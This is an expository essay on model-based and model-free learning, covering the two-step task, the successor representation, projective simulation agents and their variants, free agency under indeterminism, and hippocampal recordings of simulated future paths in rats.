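Spoiling a food gives the experimenter one chance to observe a change in behaviour. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task for people in which the value of the outcomes keeps changing.

On each trial, a participant chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, while B mostly leads to the blue one. Each screen offers two more options, which sometimes pay money. Their chances of paying drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning. Daw and colleagues told participants that each symbol led mainly to one screen, but not which one.

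The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly gets the blue screen and wins there. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, since A led to money. A learner with a model of the task works out the value of each symbol from the values of the two screens:

$$V(A) = 0.7\,V(\text{pink}) + 0.3\,V(\text{blue}), \qquad V(B) = 0.3\,V(\text{pink}) + 0.7\,V(\text{blue})$$

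If the win raises the value of the blue screen by 0.2, A gains 0.06 and B gains 0.14. The learner should now be more inclined to switch to B, even though it won after choosing A. The table shows whether each strategy makes the learner more likely to repeat its choice or switch after each kind of trial.

| Last transition | Last result | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Win | Repeat | Repeat |
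| Rare | Win | Repeat | Switch |
| Common | No win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare | No win | Switch | Repeat |

Seventeen people completed 201 trials each, and as a group they showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their choice, as the model-free strategy predicts, but the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Individually, fourteen participants showed the first effect, ten showed the second, and seven showed both. Daw and colleagues fitted a model in which each person's choices depend on a weighted average of the two kinds of value. The median weight was 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based values.

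### Why two-step results are hard to read

The model-free share may partly reflect confusion about the task. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) found that people given more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, their informal account of the project, describes how they came to the subject by accident. In an earlier experiment, rewards had negative effects that neither strategy could explain. They concluded that participants had misunderstood the task, and rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions.

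In a poster with almost the same title, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) describe two versions of the story, one about magic carpets and one about spaceships, with 45 participants in all. They also simulated learners that plan with a wrong model, such as one in which a symbol can be unlucky. Someone who believes that A affects their luck on the next screen may take a win as a reason to choose A again, whichever screen came up. This looks like the model-free pattern, although the person is reasoning from a model.

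The finding has not fully replicated. A preregistered replication with 59 people used the magic carpet story and found a mixture of the two patterns, even after excluding participants who failed questions about the task. Another group in the same study saw the options in fixed positions, so each symbol always required the same key. The effect of reward was stronger in this group, although the fitted weights barely changed. The model-free pattern may therefore partly reflect a learned link between a symbol and a movement, as expected of a habit.

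*Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* describes an experiment in which 21 people did not know which feature of the first symbols determined the transitions. As a group, they showed the effect of reward but no sign of using the correct model. This result fits ordinary model-free learning, but it also fits Hare and Feher da Silva's explanation, since people without the right model may have used a wrong one. More recent studies still find mixtures of model-based and model-free behaviour. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of people with alcohol use disorder, the average weight on model-based values was 0.63, but the weight alone does not show which explanation is right.

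A habit can also be mistaken for planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that model-free strategies can look model-based under some conditions. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, found that small changes to the task can have the same effect. A habit might resemble planning if it responds to memory as well as to the present screen. Someone who has practised the rule "after a win on blue, choose B" would switch after a rare win just as a planner would, without working anything out.

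### One system or two

*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) summarises the prevailing view that the brain has two systems for learning from reward. One takes the structure of the task into account, and the other relies on simple associations between stimulus and response.

The best support for this view comes from experiments on rats with damage to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Russek and colleagues report that rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum fail to adjust their behaviour when a food loses its value. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum do adjust, even after training long enough to produce a habit in healthy rats. Damage can therefore disrupt either kind of behaviour while sparing the other.

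Daw and colleagues also scanned people's brains during the two-step task. Activity in the lower part of the striatum reflected both model-free and model-based values, in proportions that matched each person's choices, although the researchers had expected it to follow model-free prediction errors alone. Other researchers have since disputed that analysis and found no model-free errors in the region, so it remains unclear which kinds of value its activity reflects.

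The systems might also cooperate. In Dyna, an architecture proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a program uses spare time to replay past experiences or generate new ones from a model, then learns from them by the ordinary model-free rule. A habit trained this way would contain the results of planning, even though the program would not plan when it acts. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn to choose between the two kinds of control, and concluded that the demands of the environment guide the balance between them. Hare and Feher da Silva think this division is too simple, because people form many different models of a task.

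The grade depends on whether a particular response, after a particular amount of training, changes when the value of its expected outcome changes, so a grader does not have to know how many systems a brain contains. A response can change in this way without involving simulation.

### A stored summary of what follows

A system can take account of outcomes without running through events one by one. It can instead store how often it expects to visit each state, given where it is now. This is the *successor representation*, which Russek and colleagues credit to the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. If *s* is the present state and *s′* a possible later one, the stored quantity is

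$$M(s, s') = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, I(s_t = s') \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here *I* is 1 whenever the system is in state *s′* and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts visits. The discount γ gives later visits less weight, and *E* takes the average over the ways events might go if the system keeps to its current policy. The system separately stores the reward *w* that it expects in each state, and calculates the value of its present state by multiplying and adding:

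$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s, s')\, w(s')$$

This calculation takes a single step, however far away the reward is. The drawback is memory use, since a task with 100 states needs a table of 10,000 entries.

The system can pass a devaluation test because it stores visits and rewards separately. After the food has made the rat ill, the table still predicts that pressing the lever leads to food, but the reward stored for food drops, and so does the value of pressing. Latent learning works the same way. Exploring a maze fills in the table, and a single meal then gives value to every state from which the rat expects to reach the food.

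Menezes and colleagues tested this with simulated rats that combined a successor representation with neural networks. After 50 trials of exploration without reward, these agents learned to reach a reward faster than agents that had not explored. Like Karn and Munn's rats, they learned best if their exploration had led them to the future location of the reward. This is because the successor representation depends on the agent's policy and so reflects where the agent used to go. A system that never looks ahead step by step can therefore reproduce both latent learning and its dependence on how the animal explored.

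The two-step task has the same limitation when used to test for simulation. Its transition probabilities never change, so a participant could store how often each first choice leads to each second-stage state and update only the rewards. A win after a rare transition would then shift their preference toward the other first-stage symbol, as it does for a planner. So the choices that researchers call model-based in this task are evidence of some knowledge of its structure, but that knowledge may be a stored summary.

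### A maze with four places

A small maze shows what the summary leaves out. A rat starts in a box and can turn left into passage L or right into passage R. Passage L leads to a food room with a reward of 10, and passage R is a dead end. The four states are the start box, the two passages and the food room. For simplicity, γ is 1, which means later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

Three learners have explored this maze, and all of them turn left. The model-free learner has stored values of 10 for turning left and 0 for turning right. The second learner has stored a successor representation, which predicts one visit to L and one to the food room after a left turn, and one visit to R after a right turn. The planner has stored the individual links: a left turn leads to L, L leads to the food room, and a right turn leads to R.

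Now the experimenter moves the food from the food room to passage R. Instead of letting the rat walk from the starting point, the experimenter puts the rat directly into the empty food room and then into R, where it eats. The model-free learner still has a value of 10 stored for turning left, so it turns left. The successor learner now expects a reward of 0 in the food room and 10 in R, so it values turning left at 0 and turning right at 10, and it turns right, as the planner does.

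In another test, the food stays in the food room but the doors change. L becomes a dead end, and a new door connects R to the food room. The experimenter again puts the rat into each passage to let it discover the change, and then returns it to the start. The planner combines the links and turns right, because a right turn leads to R and R now leads to food. The successor learner has updated its entries for the two passages, but not those for the turns at the start. From those old entries, the learner still predicts that turning left leads to the food room, so the learner turns left.

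| Learner | At first | After the food moves | After the doors change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Left | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | Left | Right | Left (wrong) |
| Planner | Left | Right | Right |

Moving only the food would not distinguish the successor learner from the planner. Russek and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of larger mazes, where an agent with the original successor representation could adapt to a new reward but not to a blocked path. They note some early evidence that animals do find detours, so this representation alone probably does not explain everything animals can do. An agent that uses it falls between two grades of agency, because it chooses by expected consequences, unlike a creature of habit, but cannot go through those consequences in order.

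Researchers can run both tests on people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a design in which participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped. Finally, they choose between the two starting stimuli. Someone who relies purely on a successor representation should adjust to swapped rewards but not to swapped third stimuli.

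People who adjust less well to changed sequences may still be planning. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) includes a simulated planner that learns about rewards three times as fast as it learns about transitions. Such a planner could choose badly after a sequence changes because its model of the transitions is out of date.

Passing both tests does not show that an animal plans at the moment of choice either, because a successor learner can correct its table between the change and the choice. Russek and colleagues describe a version that replays earlier experiences while idle. In the four-place maze, it could replay a left turn into L, combine this with what it has since learned about L, and correct the entry for turning left. Replaying a right turn would correct the other entry. Back at the start, it would turn right using stored numbers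 alone, having done its simulation during the pause. If the experimenter shortened the pause or filled it with another task, this learner would probably turn left again, while a rat that plans at the moment of choice should still turn right.

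## Projective simulation: one model that covers the range

A rat's choices rarely show whether it planned at the junction or relied on stored numbers. Changing one step of its processing while keeping the rest is also much harder than in an artificial agent. Projective simulation (PS) is especially useful for grading because a few settings determine how much happens inside the agent between percept and action. In the simplest version, a percept leads straight to an action. In others, the agent can reject an action before carrying it out, borrow a response from a similar situation, or compose an action it has never performed.

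### From percept to action

A PS agent's memory is a network of *clips*. Briegel and De las Cuevas define a clip as a short sequence of remembered percepts and actions, which may be real or fictitious. In most of their examples, a clip contains only one percept or one action. Arrows connect the clips, and each arrow has a weight *h*.

They illustrate the model with the invasion game, the arrow game that Räz later used in his argument about learning. The attacker and the defender start face to face at a door in a wall, and the defender has to reach the next door first. If the attacker shows an arrow pointing right, one cycle of the game goes like this:

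1. The arrow activates the clip that represents it in the defender's memory.
2. That clip activates another one at random, with heavier arrows more likely to be followed. A series of such jumps is a *random walk*.
3. When the walk reaches an action clip, such as "move right", the defender carries out the action.
4. If the defender blocks the attacker, it receives a reward λ, which strengthens the connections it has just used.

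If the walk goes directly from a percept clip *s* to an action clip *a*, the probability of that action is

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} h(s,a')}$$

All weights start at 1, so at first every action is equally likely. After each cycle, the weight of the pair that has just occurred changes by the rule

$$h \leftarrow h - \gamma(h-1) + \lambda$$

while all other pairs follow

$$h \leftarrow h - \gamma(h-1)$$

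The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the agent forgets, by pulling every weight back toward 1. In the simplest case, λ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Without forgetting (γ = 0), only successes change the weights. The two possible moves start with weights of 1 each, so the defender has a 1/2 chance of success. After it moves right and blocks the attacker, that move has a weight of 2, and the chance of repeating it is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. The chance rises to 3/4 after a second success and to 9/10 after eight.

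### Checking an action before taking it

In the version above, the defender carries out the first action the walk reaches. Briegel and De las Cuevas also describe an agent that can reject an action. Each link between a percept and an action carries an "emotion tag", which records whether the action earned a reward the last time the agent took it after that percept. If the tag is positive, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the walk restarts from the percept clip. The *reflection time* R is the maximum number of attempts, and on the last attempt the agent acts regardless of the tag.

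Suppose the defender has had one success, so that it reaches the correct move with probability 2/3 and only that move has a positive tag. With R = 2, it fails only if both walks lead to the wrong move:

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{8}{9}$$

If *p* is the chance that a single walk reaches the correct move, the chance of success in *R* walks is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*R*</sup>.

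This formula does not apply before the first reward. With *p* = 1/2 and R = 2 it would give a 3/4 chance of success, but no action has a positive tag yet, so the agent rejects the first draw and acts on the second, which is correct half the time. An early failure does not raise this chance. A defender that has moved left and failed could in principle work out that it should move right, but in the model a negative tag has the same effect as a missing one.

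Reflection can lower the defender's chance of success if the attacker changes the meaning of the arrow. If this happens right after the defender's first success, a defender without reflection chooses the new correct move with probability 1/3. With R = 2, the probability is only 1/9, because the old move still has its positive tag and the defender succeeds only if both walks lead to the new move. A failure turns the old move's tag negative, and the probability returns to 1/3. Once the defender succeeds with the new move, the two weights are equal and reflection helps again, raising the probability of success from 1/2 to 3/4.

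When the symbols stay the same throughout a run, reflection helps the defender learn. In simulations with γ = 1/50, averaged over 1,000 runs, defenders with R = 2 learned faster than those with R = 1. This advantage disappears if the extra walks take so long that the attacker gets through first.

### Forgetting and flexibility

In another set of runs, the attacker reversed the meaning of the symbols at step 250. Defenders that never forgot were close to blocking every attack by then, but they recovered slowly. Each symbol had appeared about 125 times, so the old response probably had a weight above 100, while the new one started at 1. Defenders with a higher γ recovered faster but never became as reliable.

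Briegel and De las Cuevas derive an approximate formula that shows how much forgetting lowers the long-run success rate. With two symbols, two moves and no reflection, the rate is about 96% for γ = 1/50 and about 83% for γ = 1/10. Reflection can make up much of the loss. In their runs, defenders that combined forgetting with R = 2 adapted quickly and still reached a high success rate.

They also compared reflection with two other ways of reusing experience. One was *experience replay*, in which a program stores past events and learns from them again. The other was Dyna, Sutton's architecture for learning from events generated by a model. All three methods sped up learning in the invasion game. Only reflection also raised the final success rate, although a larger reward could have done the same for the other two.

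The methods also differ in timing. Replay and Dyna change stored values, usually before the next choice, while reflection filters actions at the moment of choice without changing the weights. A game with two symbols and two moves is too simple to show which approach is better in general. Briegel and De las Cuevas themselves expected methods based on Q-learning to do better on tasks that need long-term planning.

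### Borrowing a response from a similar situation

The walks described so far go directly from a percept to an action, but a walk can also pass through other percepts. To show this, Briegel and De las Cuevas first trained the defender with red arrows and then switched to blue ones. A defender that stored the two colours separately had to learn the blue arrows from scratch, though this was still easier than a reversal because the defender had nothing to unlearn.

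In another version, they linked the clips for arrows of the same shape, with a weight *K*. A blue arrow could then activate the memory of a red one, which led to the right move. Suppose the defender already responds correctly to red almost always, and *K* = 1. When the first blue arrow appears, the walk has three equally likely continuations: the correct move, the wrong move and the red arrow. The first and third lead to success, so the defender starts with a success rate of about 2/3 instead of 1/2. A larger *K* raises this further.

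The programmers had decided in advance that shape was the relevant similarity. In *Projective simulation with generalization*, Melnikov, Makmal and colleagues (2017) let the agent learn which similarities are relevant. The agent creates abstract clips, such as one that stands for any red signal, and rewards strengthen the useful ones. Their example is a driver, who has to attend to colour at a traffic light but to shape when following arrows to the airport. In one of their tasks, an agent that cannot generalise does no better than chance, however much memory it has, while the agent with abstract clips can learn.

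Association can also delay action. If *K* is too large, the red and blue clips can activate each other again and again before the walk reaches an action. Briegel and De las Cuevas describe such an agent as "busy with itself". With *K* = 2, the average time that the walk spent among these intermediate clips grew until it settled at around 1.4 steps. When the researchers added a deadline of two steps, association still helped at first, but in the long run defenders with a large *K* did much worse, because they often arrived too late even when they had chosen the right door.

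### Inventing an action

The most ambitious version of the game adds a second dimension. The defender has learned to move left, right, up and down, and the attacker starts moving diagonally, up and to the right. The defender could make this move by running both motors at once, but the move is not yet in its repertoire. Moving either right or up earns a reward of 1, and the diagonal move would earn 4.

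At first, the defender learns to move right about half the time and up the other half. When the weights of both moves pass a threshold, the program merges the two action clips into a new one that runs both motors and starts with the sum of their weights. If right and up have a weight of 10 each, the diagonal move starts with 20, about half of the total. The program forbids impossible combinations, such as left with right. In the published run, the defender first learned to move into the correct quadrant and later discovered the diagonal move.

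Briegel and De las Cuevas describe this as simulating the movement by chance before trying it out, but the program merges the two moves because both have been successful, not because it has worked out that a diagonal move would block the attacker. Only the reward after the real action shows whether the combination is any good. Reflection would delay the discovery. The new clip has no positive tag, while right and up do, so with R = 2 the defender would make the diagonal move only if it came up twice in a row. That would reduce the move's initial chance from about 1/2 to about 1/4.

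### Does the walk simulate the future?

Briegel gives two reasons for calling the process a simulation of plausible future experience. The process takes place only in memory, and sequences that were frequent in the past are also frequent in the walk. The second reason would be convincing if the walk included what happened after the action, but in the invasion game the walk stops at the action. No clip represents the attacker arriving at a blocked door, and the tag records only that the move earned a reward last time.

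The basic agent would therefore fail the tests for dependence on expected outcomes. If it came to find the food repulsive while away from the lever, the weight and the tag for pressing would stay the same, and it would keep pressing until pressing led to a bad result. In the four-place maze, it would keep turning left after the experimenter moved the food or after the doors changed.

Reflection goes beyond a reflex, since the agent runs through possible actions without carrying them out, and a remembered result affects which one it takes. But the agent looks that result up instead of deriving it from a world model. In a footnote, Briegel and De las Cuevas accept that one could summarise the whole simulation as a rule for updating the policy. For example, a defender with weights of 2 and 1 and R = 2 behaves on the next arrow exactly like a defender with weights of 8 and 1 and no reflection,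 and both succeed with a probability of 8/9. They differ after a reversal, because a single failure raises the reflecting defender's chance of success from 1/9 to 1/3, while the other defender's stays at 1/9.

The table places the four versions of the agent on the range.

| Version | What happens between percept and action | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transition | One random draw, using learned weights | A reflex with random variation, which learning can change |
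| Reflection | The agent draws actions and rejects those without a remembered reward | Stored history that can veto an action |
| Association | The walk passes through similar percepts | Stored history applied to new percepts |
| Invented clips | The agent can draw a new combination of known actions | Invention without predicted consequences |

The model's definitions allow more than these experiments used. A clip could contain a percept, an action and the percept that followed, and the agent could recall what an action had led to by walking through such clips. By recombining the clips, it might predict something it had never experienced. Homeyer and Lini's reasons for ranking the PS agent above programs that do not project fit such an agent better than they fit the defender in the basic game.

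### Learning the best policy without predictions

The basic agent is a model-free learner because it stores no consequences. Its PS weights are sums of the rewards each action has already earned, whereas the Q-values in Q-learning are estimates of the reward that will follow an action. Melnikov and colleagues report that this is enough in tasks where each choice is independent of the others, as in the invasion game with fixed symbols. With γ = 0, the agent approaches the optimal policy as its experience grows without limit.

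Rewards that arrive late require an additional mechanism, called *glow*. When the agent uses a connection, its glow is set to 1, and the glow then shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step. When a reward arrives, each connection gains the reward multiplied by its remaining glow. If glow halves at every step, a connection used two steps before the rewarded action gains a quarter of the reward.

Boyajian, Clausen and colleagues (2020), in *On the convergence of projective-simulation–based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes*, asked whether an agent of this kind always ends up with the best policy. A Markov decision process is a task in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, apart from chance. The standard PS agent does not necessarily reach the optimal policy in every such task. Boyajian and colleagues therefore counted the number of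 episodes *N* in which the agent had used each connection, and based its choices on

$$\tilde{h} = \frac{h}{N+1}$$

This is close to the average discounted reward that followed the action, so an action no longer gains an advantage just because the agent has tried it more often. They also made the agent's choices less random over time, but slowly enough that it never stopped trying any action.

They proved that, with these changes, the agent's policy converges to the optimal one with probability 1. The proof applies to episodic tasks with finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and a discount factor of at most 1/3. With a discount factor of 1/3, a reward three steps later counts for 1/27 of an immediate one, so the theorem covers only short-sighted agents.

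Boyajian and colleagues attribute this restriction to their method of proof, not to the model. Q-learning updates its estimate for one state using its stored estimate for the next. The modified PS agent instead waits for the actual rewards, much as Monte Carlo methods do, which makes it harder to prove that its errors shrink.

The agent in the proof has one layer of percept clips connected directly to one layer of action clips. The result therefore supports PS as a learning method only in its simplest form, without reflection or invented clips. It also shows that optimal behaviour is weak evidence of simulation, since this agent can learn the best policy without predicting the effects of its actions.

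### Adding a learned world model

Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2025) write in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* that researchers have mostly used PS for model-free learning. Their own agent learns a world model and combines PS with active inference, the theory behind Friston's three classes of behaviour.

A FEPS agent stores its world model and its policy in separate networks. The world model's connections run from one situation to the next, with a separate set for each action, so the agent can predict what it will observe if it takes that action. Some situations look the same, so the agent has several clips, called *clones*, for each observation. With experience, each clone can come to represent that observation in a different context.

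The agent learns this model without any reward from its environment. At every step it predicts the next observation and records the connections it used, until a prediction fails. Each recorded connection then gains weight according to how many correct predictions it contributed to. If three predictions in a row are correct and the fourth is wrong, the first connection gains three units, the second gains two, the third gains one and the fourth gains nothing.

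To give the agent a task, the researchers mark one observation, the target, as preferred. A calculation passes this preference backward through the model, so that clips that lead to the target also gain value, and then the clips that lead to those. The agent scores each action by how well the expected next clip matches these preferences and by how uncertain the result is. In the usual setting, it favours actions that bring it closer to the target and actions whose outcome it cannot yet predict, because it can learn from the unpredictable ones.

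Pazem and colleagues tested the agent on two simulated tasks. In one, a light comes on, and an animal has to wait one step before pressing a lever to get food. If it presses too early, it has to start again. The light looks the same before and after the wait, so the agent can succeed only by remembering what came before.

They trained two groups of 100 agents for 4,000 episodes of 80 steps. One group had the food as its goal from the start, while the other first explored at random. Most agents learned to use one clone when the light comes on and another for the step after the wait, and these agents found the optimal policy. Some of the agents that had pursued the food from the start never learned to use their clones consistently. The calculation looked two steps ahead, so it gave value to waiting as well as to the final press. Looking one step ahead would have been enough only to choose the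 press.

The other task was a three-by-three grid with food in one corner. The agent could smell the food at four strengths, so several of the nine cells smelled the same. With the best settings, agents correctly predicted an average of up to 69 observations in a row, compared with 60 for agents that moved at random during training. The agents could also consider several possible positions at once and rule out those that did not fit the next smell. This roughly doubled the number of correct predictions in a row.

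The researchers then moved the target to the opposite corner. Agents that had learned a good model reached it by nearly optimal paths, without further experience of the grid. The main remaining error came from confusion about position. From the cell directly below the original target, agents needed 1.5 steps on average instead of one, probably because they mistook their position half the time.

This flexibility resembles success in a devaluation test, since the agent's behaviour changes as soon as the outcome's value does. The agent should also be able to handle changed doors once it has learned the new connections, because it recalculates each clip's value from individual links. Pazem and colleagues did not report a test with changed doors.

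Pazem and colleagues also state that their FEPS agents "do not simulate possible future scenarios" when planning. The agents work out preferences backward from the target instead of running through sequences of actions and their results, a method they compare to the successor representation. The basic PS agent does run through clips when it chooses an action, but it predicts no consequences. FEPS therefore has the world model that the basic agent lacks, but its planning is still not simulation as this range defines it.

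The method does not yet scale well. The number of possible connections is

$$N_{\text{actions}} \times (N_{\text{observations}} \times N_{\text{clones}})^2$$

The lever task needed 2 × (3 × 2)² = 72 connections, and the grid, with three clones per smell, needed 4 × (4 × 3)² = 576. Doubling the clones would quadruple either number. An agent can therefore learn a large environment where most places look different but fail in a smaller one where many look alike.

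### Chance and actions that belong to the agent

Every version of projective simulation relies on chance, and Briegel accepts that random action is not free action. Briegel and Müller address the more basic question of whether we can attribute an event to an agent at all, as we attribute a book's fall to the cat that pushed it.

Briegel and Müller present a dilemma. If the world is deterministic, events long before the cat's birth already settled that the book would fall, so the cat seems to make no real difference. If the world is indeterministic, the fall seems to be a matter of chance, and again not due to the cat. Many philosophers think agency is possible in a deterministic world. Briegel and Müller doubt this, but set the question aside because they think physics gives us excellent reasons to believe our world is indeterministic.

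The objection from chance is clearest in the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's *replay argument*. Suppose we reran the same situation 900 times with the defender that succeeds with probability 8/9. It would block the attacker in about 800 runs and fail in about 100. According to the argument, whether it blocks the attacker in the actual run is then just a matter of luck, so we cannot attribute the result to the defender.

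Briegel and Müller reply that this description leaves out the agent. The 8/9 chance comes from the defender's earlier actions and their results, and for an untrained defender it would be only 1/2. They also distinguish PS from a system that calculates the odds and then tosses a coin. In PS, the random steps occur within the agent's memory, and each one draws on the agent's history and contributes to the choice. They also question whether the replay is well defined, because real agents are affected by their surroundings, and a cosmic ray might alter the agent's memory in one rerun but not in another.

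The point about history is convincing to the extent that it shows the defender affects the probabilities. Briegel and Müller's contrast with the coin toss holds only in versions of PS with reflection or longer walks. They write that no random process leads from percept to action "in one direct leap", but in the simplest invasion game a single random draw takes the defender from the arrow to the move.

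Even then, an opponent can say that the agent's history explains only how likely each result was, and that the result itself was due to chance. Briegel and Müller accept that nothing explains why the walk took one step and not another, but they deny that this makes the step an accident, since it arose from the agent's own development. We attribute a darts player's hit to her skill even if the same throw would sometimes miss. But she is trying to hit the target every time, whereas in PS the random walk also determines which action the agent tries. Whether we can attribute the action to the agent therefore depends on whether attribution requires explaining why it took this action instead of another.

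*A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism* (Müller and Briegel, 2018) sets out four conditions for free agency. The agent must influence what happens, be able to respond in more than one way, behave flexibly and adapt through learning, and act in ways that make sense for it. A thermostat fails because it always responds the same way to a given temperature. A lottery machine can produce different results, but only erratically. Müller and Briegel argue that projective simulation meets all four conditions and conclude that free agency is possible in an indeterministic world. They admit that it is hard to say what "making sense" means for an artificial agent.

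None of the four conditions requires the agent to predict the effects of its action, so an agent could be free in this sense and still get a low grade for simulation. Its grade also does not depend on whether its randomness is genuine. Briegel and Müller acknowledge that a PS agent using a computer's deterministic pseudo-random numbers would behave much the same in most situations.

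## Testing for simulated futures inside the system

Reading the code of a projective simulation agent shows whether it predicts the results of its actions. This method doesn't work for rats, which have no code, or for neural networks, whose weights are set by training without anyone deciding what they represent. Behavioural tests often can't answer the question either, because a learner with a stored summary of what usually follows can pass devaluation and latent learning tests. Researchers therefore record a system's internal activity while it decides and, where they can, change that activity.

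The idea behind these tests goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he proposed that an organism might carry in its head a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions. It could then try out alternatives on the model, choose the best one and react to situations before they arose.

### Four marks of simulation

We can write Craik's proposal as two steps. A model *T* predicts the state that would follow if the system took action *a* in its present state *s*, and a function *V* scores that predicted state:

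$$\hat{s}_a = T(s, a), \qquad a^{*} = \arg\max_a V(\hat{s}_a)$$

The system then takes *a*\*, the action with the highest score. For the person whose street is closed, *s* is her position at the barrier, and *a* is the bridge or the canal. Her model predicts that the market will block the bridge, so the bridge scores low and she takes the canal. Real systems may only approximate this, over many steps and with some randomness, but a system that simulates in order to choose should show four marks.

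A system that simulates possible futures needs *detached activity*, which is activity that neither its present input nor its present movement explains. While the person stands at the barrier, something in her brain has to represent the bridge. If all her brain activity followed from what she was seeing and doing, it would be perception or muscle control, and none of it would simulate a possible future.

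Memories and dreams are detached too, so to count as a simulated future, the content must also *depend on the action considered*. When warmth prepares *E. coli* for low oxygen, the preparation is the same whatever the cell does next, so it can't help the cell choose between actions. The basic projective simulation agent also lacks this dependence, because its random walk stops at the action, before reaching a result.

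Someone could picture both routes in detail and still pick one at random, so the system also has to evaluate the outcomes it simulates, by scoring them or at least rejecting those that fail.

Finally, the simulation must have a *causal effect on the choice*. Researchers may be able to read a future path from brain activity that the brain does not use to decide, just as a passenger can hear how fast an engine is turning although the engine makes no use of the sound. To rule this out, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the choice changes.

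### Rats at a choice point

Much of the evidence from animals comes from *place cells*, nerve cells in the hippocampus that each fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place. Once researchers know where each cell fires, they can estimate, or *decode*, the animal's position from the firing alone. The decoded position usually matches the real one, but sometimes it moves ahead of the animal.

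Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural ensembles in CA3 transiently encode paths forward of the animal at a decision point*, recorded cells in CA3, a region of the hippocampus. When a rat at a decision point looked in one direction, cells that represented places in that direction fired over about half a second. What the rat saw in that direction may have contributed to the activity.

To link this kind of activity to behaviour, researchers need to record many cells at once in an animal that visits its whole surroundings. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded 103 to 250 cells at a time in four rats. The rats searched a two-metre by two-metre arena with 36 wells. On each trial, a rat first had to find liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well. It could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed the same all day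 and moved the next day. For the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable well was a new one each time, so every trip home was between a start and a goal that the rat had not combined before.

While the rats sat still, their place cells sometimes fired in short bursts that traced a path across the arena. Pfeiffer and Foster found 2,028 of these events, which lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and two metres. When a rat was away from home, the traced paths ended at the home well more often than anywhere else. They also matched the route the rat took next better than the route it had just taken, even during the first 19 trials. If the rat then went somewhere other than home, the events matched that route and included the home well less often.

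In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,756 cells in 12 rats as the animals ran up the central arm of a maze and turned left or right at the end. Since a rat enters only one side arm at a time, activity for the other arm represents a future that does not happen.

As the rats approached the fork, cells for the left arm and cells for the right arm could fire in turn, switching about eight times a second, once per cycle. A rat running at 50 centimetres per second covers about six centimetres in each cycle. Kay and colleagues found 141 periods in which the decoded position switched sides for at least four cycles in a row, and 93 of these were individually unlikely to be due to chance. Single cells also fired on alternate cycles more often before the choice than after it. The alternation did not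 require the rat to stop and look around, and it did not reliably predict which arm the rat would enter.

| Study | Detached activity | Depends on the action | Evaluation | Causal effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Redish | Yes, though the rat was looking that way | Probably | Not shown | Not shown |
| Pfeiffer and Foster | Yes | Partly: the path changes with the destination | Indirect: the goal is favoured | Not shown, but the activity predicts the route |
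| Kay and colleagues | Yes | Yes: the left and right arms take turns | Not shown | Not shown, and no reliable prediction |

The evidence for evaluation is the weakest. The paths traced by the activity in Pfeiffer and Foster's rats favoured the home well. Time spent there does not explain this, because places where the rats had spent longer did not stand out. Neither did the last unpredictable well, which was never the right place to go next. So the activity reflects what matters to the rat, but it could favour paths to a goal the rat had already chosen, without comparing alternatives.

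Kay and colleagues have the better evidence that rats represent alternatives, since they found activity for both paths. But they found no reliable link between that activity and the rat's choice, such as either arm's activity growing stronger or lasting longer when the rat was about to choose it. The other study complements theirs because it found activity that predicts the route, though that activity usually depicts a single path.

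### Planning or memory

The same sequences may serve memory instead of planning. Place cells also repeat past routes during sleep, called *replay*, when the animal has no route to choose. Pfeiffer and Foster suggest that the events they recorded might strengthen the links between places along a route and their associated values or actions, for the rat to use later. In that case the rat would resemble the successor learner that corrects its table during a pause and then chooses from stored numbers.

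*Skipping ahead*, a review of the brain circuits involved, argues for both functions. On an animal's first run through a new environment, the fast sequences that accompany movement are absent. They appear with experience and then predict the path just ahead. We would expect this if the animal has to learn a map before it can look ahead on it, but also if the sequences were part of learning the map.

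The direction of the sequences is another reason for doubt. *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* reported sequences for an arm of a maze that rats had not yet explored but expected to contain a reward. Its reviewers pointed out that as many sequences ran backward as forward, whereas sequences representing the path to the reward should mostly run forward, and they recommended toning down the claims about constructed paths. Backward sequences do not rule out planning, though, since a planner can also start at the goal and work back.

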